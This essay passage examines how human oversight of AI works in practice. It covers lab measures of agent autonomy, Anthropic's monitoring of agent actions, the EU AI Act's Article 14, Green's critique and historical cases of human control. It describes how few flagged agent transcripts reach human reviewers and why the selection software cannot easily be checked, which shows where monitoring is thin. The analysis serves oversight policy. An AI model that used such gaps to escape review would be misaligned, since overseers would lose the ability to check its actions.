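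OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose a team hands over 60 tasks and the agents finish 24, a success rate of 40%. The next month the team hands over only the 30 easiest and the agents finish 21, so the success rate rises to 70% even though the agents finished fewer tasks. OpenAI's agents almost certainly improved, but nobody can tell from the rate alone how much of the increase came from better agents rather than better delegation.

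Results also varied widely around the average. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Even when an agent finishes a task "unaided", a person chose the task and decides what to do with the result. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the next version. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

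OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people who work with agents every day consider many hours of human work replaceable and would still want to keep more than half of their team.

Anthropic introduced a third measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. For example, Claude might diagnose, repair and test a broken data pipeline, then ask an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*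 (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. The index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, and Claude itself supplied many of the ratings, so its exact value is somewhat uncertain.

The same report shows how little of its agents' work Anthropic can have people review. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August. One automatic system blocked about 0.002% of their actions before they happened. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. If each transcript took 15 minutes to read, checking all 100,000 would require 625 people working 40 hours a week, while checking 50 takes one person less than two working days. Reading only 50 is a reasonable use of scarce time if the software picks the right ones, but the reviewers can't find out whether it does unless they also read some transcripts that it ranked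 low.

### What Article 14 would require

A rule requiring firms to wait for a human decision could answer the argument that competition selects against slow decisions within the market it covers, because every firm there would bear the same delay. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on economic growth, lists rules against automating the work of lawyers or judges as a possible bottleneck, though its present version leaves them out.

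Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent rule of this kind. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
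- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act covers foreign companies that sell such systems in the EU, so a developer can't avoid it just by moving abroad. A European firm may still face rivals abroad that serve other markets.

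None of these duties applies yet. EU legislators postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many used in hiring, credit and education, now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The European Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready, which is a fair reason. But the delay shows that legislators can put off a human safeguard when industry finds it hard to comply.

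Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision or set a minimum time for review. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a company could install a good stop button and employ a trained overseer who almost never has time to use it. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it.

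### Green's criticism of mandatory oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they require people to catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes reliably, which the evidence suggests people can't do. He also found that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer any complaint by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Blame then moves from the officials who bought the system to the clerk who followed it.

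Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public should then be able to review and reject that justification before the agency adopts the algorithm. An agency that couldn't show that its caseworkers catch errors would have to find another safeguard or give up the algorithm, rather than let it decide alone.

Weak oversight may be better than none, but the benefit can be tiny. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the human testers would have added less than one percentage point to the share of dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. An agency that used such a small gain to justify a riskier system would leave people worse off, as Green fears.

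A better reply is that people can be useful without checking every case. EU data protection law, for example, gives people a right to human intervention when they contest certain fully automated decisions. Someone who appeals usually brings information the machine didn't have, and the reviewer can concentrate on a few cases. If 2% of the decisions in the worked example led to an appeal, spending an hour on each appeal would average 1.2 minutes per decision, and the machine wouldn't have to wait. This works only if people know that a decision has harmed them, have the energy to appeal and can still get the harm undone.

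Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that it places duties on developers and so affects how a system is designed, unlike a rule that only adds a human at the end of the process. A developer who has to make a system understandable may build a better one, even if the overseer rarely intervenes. Green's criticism would still apply if regulators relied on the developer's documents and never tested whether the overseers could do the job.

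If the law required a person to approve each job in the worked example, firms would still compete on how quickly that person did it. A firm whose reviewer takes an hour finishes in 65 minutes, while a firm whose reviewer takes one minute finishes in just over six. Both comply with the law, but the second is ten times as fast. Firms would no longer gain by removing the reviewer, but they would still gain by hurrying them. A minimum review time wouldn't fix this by itself, so regulators would also have to plant errors and penalise firms whose reviewers miss them.

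### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", even though a missile can cross between continents in about half an hour, which seems to leave little room for a slow human decision. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 had gone further. It committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

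The joint statement is a political commitment that doesn't define control or provide for inspections. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not necessarily the software that detects an attack or drafts the possible responses. A president who had six minutes and approved the only option on the screen would comply with it. Still, two rivals publicly agreed on the principle when they agreed on little else about weapons, and openly abandoning it would be somewhat embarrassing for either.

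Nuclear powers can leave launch decisions to humans partly because they have spent enormous sums on being able to wait. Missile submarines are very hard to find, so a country that has them can retaliate even after a first strike, which gives it time to check whether a warning is true before responding. A mistaken launch would also be catastrophic for the country that made it, whereas a company is much less likely to suffer badly from wrongly rejecting a job applicant. If new sensors made submarines easy to find, leaders would feel far more pressure to let machines respond at once, even if they had promised not to.

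Even a short human step can matter when the person knows something the machine doesn't take into account. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve many more than five, and he knew the system was new. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov couldn't order or forbid a launch, but his report could affect what his superiors believed. An officer who had seen only a summary written by the same warning system would have had much less reason to doubt it.

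### When a signature carries real authority

Time and independent information are of little use to someone who can't safely refuse a machine's recommendation. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks had the formal power to change the result, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons seem to have included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective, though a low rate could also mean that the software was nearly always right.

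A reviewer has usable power to refuse if refusing leaves them about as well off as approving. An employer who pays reviewers per approval, or requires a page of justification for each refusal but none for an approval, takes away much of that power without changing anyone's formal authority. The employer can also weaken that power by letting the project continue while a committee considers the refusal.

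Liability can strengthen or weaken human influence, depending on who bears it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The driver was at fault, but a single person watching a car that nearly always drives itself is in the position Bainbridge described in 1983. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the larger system as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

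A company that is liable for errors has a reason to pay for better review. Suppose reviewing each job takes an hour and costs $60, one job in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the reviewer catches half of those errors. The company then spends $120,000 on review for each error caught. Ignoring the cost of delay, the review pays for itself if an error would cost the company at least that much.

If the company has to pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes, human review is worth its cost only when an error would do at least $1.2 million of damage. Full liability would make an hour of human review worth paying for in many more jobs, but it would also give the company a reason to look for a better check. If a second AI caught 90% of the errors for a few cents, a company that cared only about its legal bill would use the AI and drop the person, unless the law required or customers wanted a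 human decision for reasons other than accuracy.
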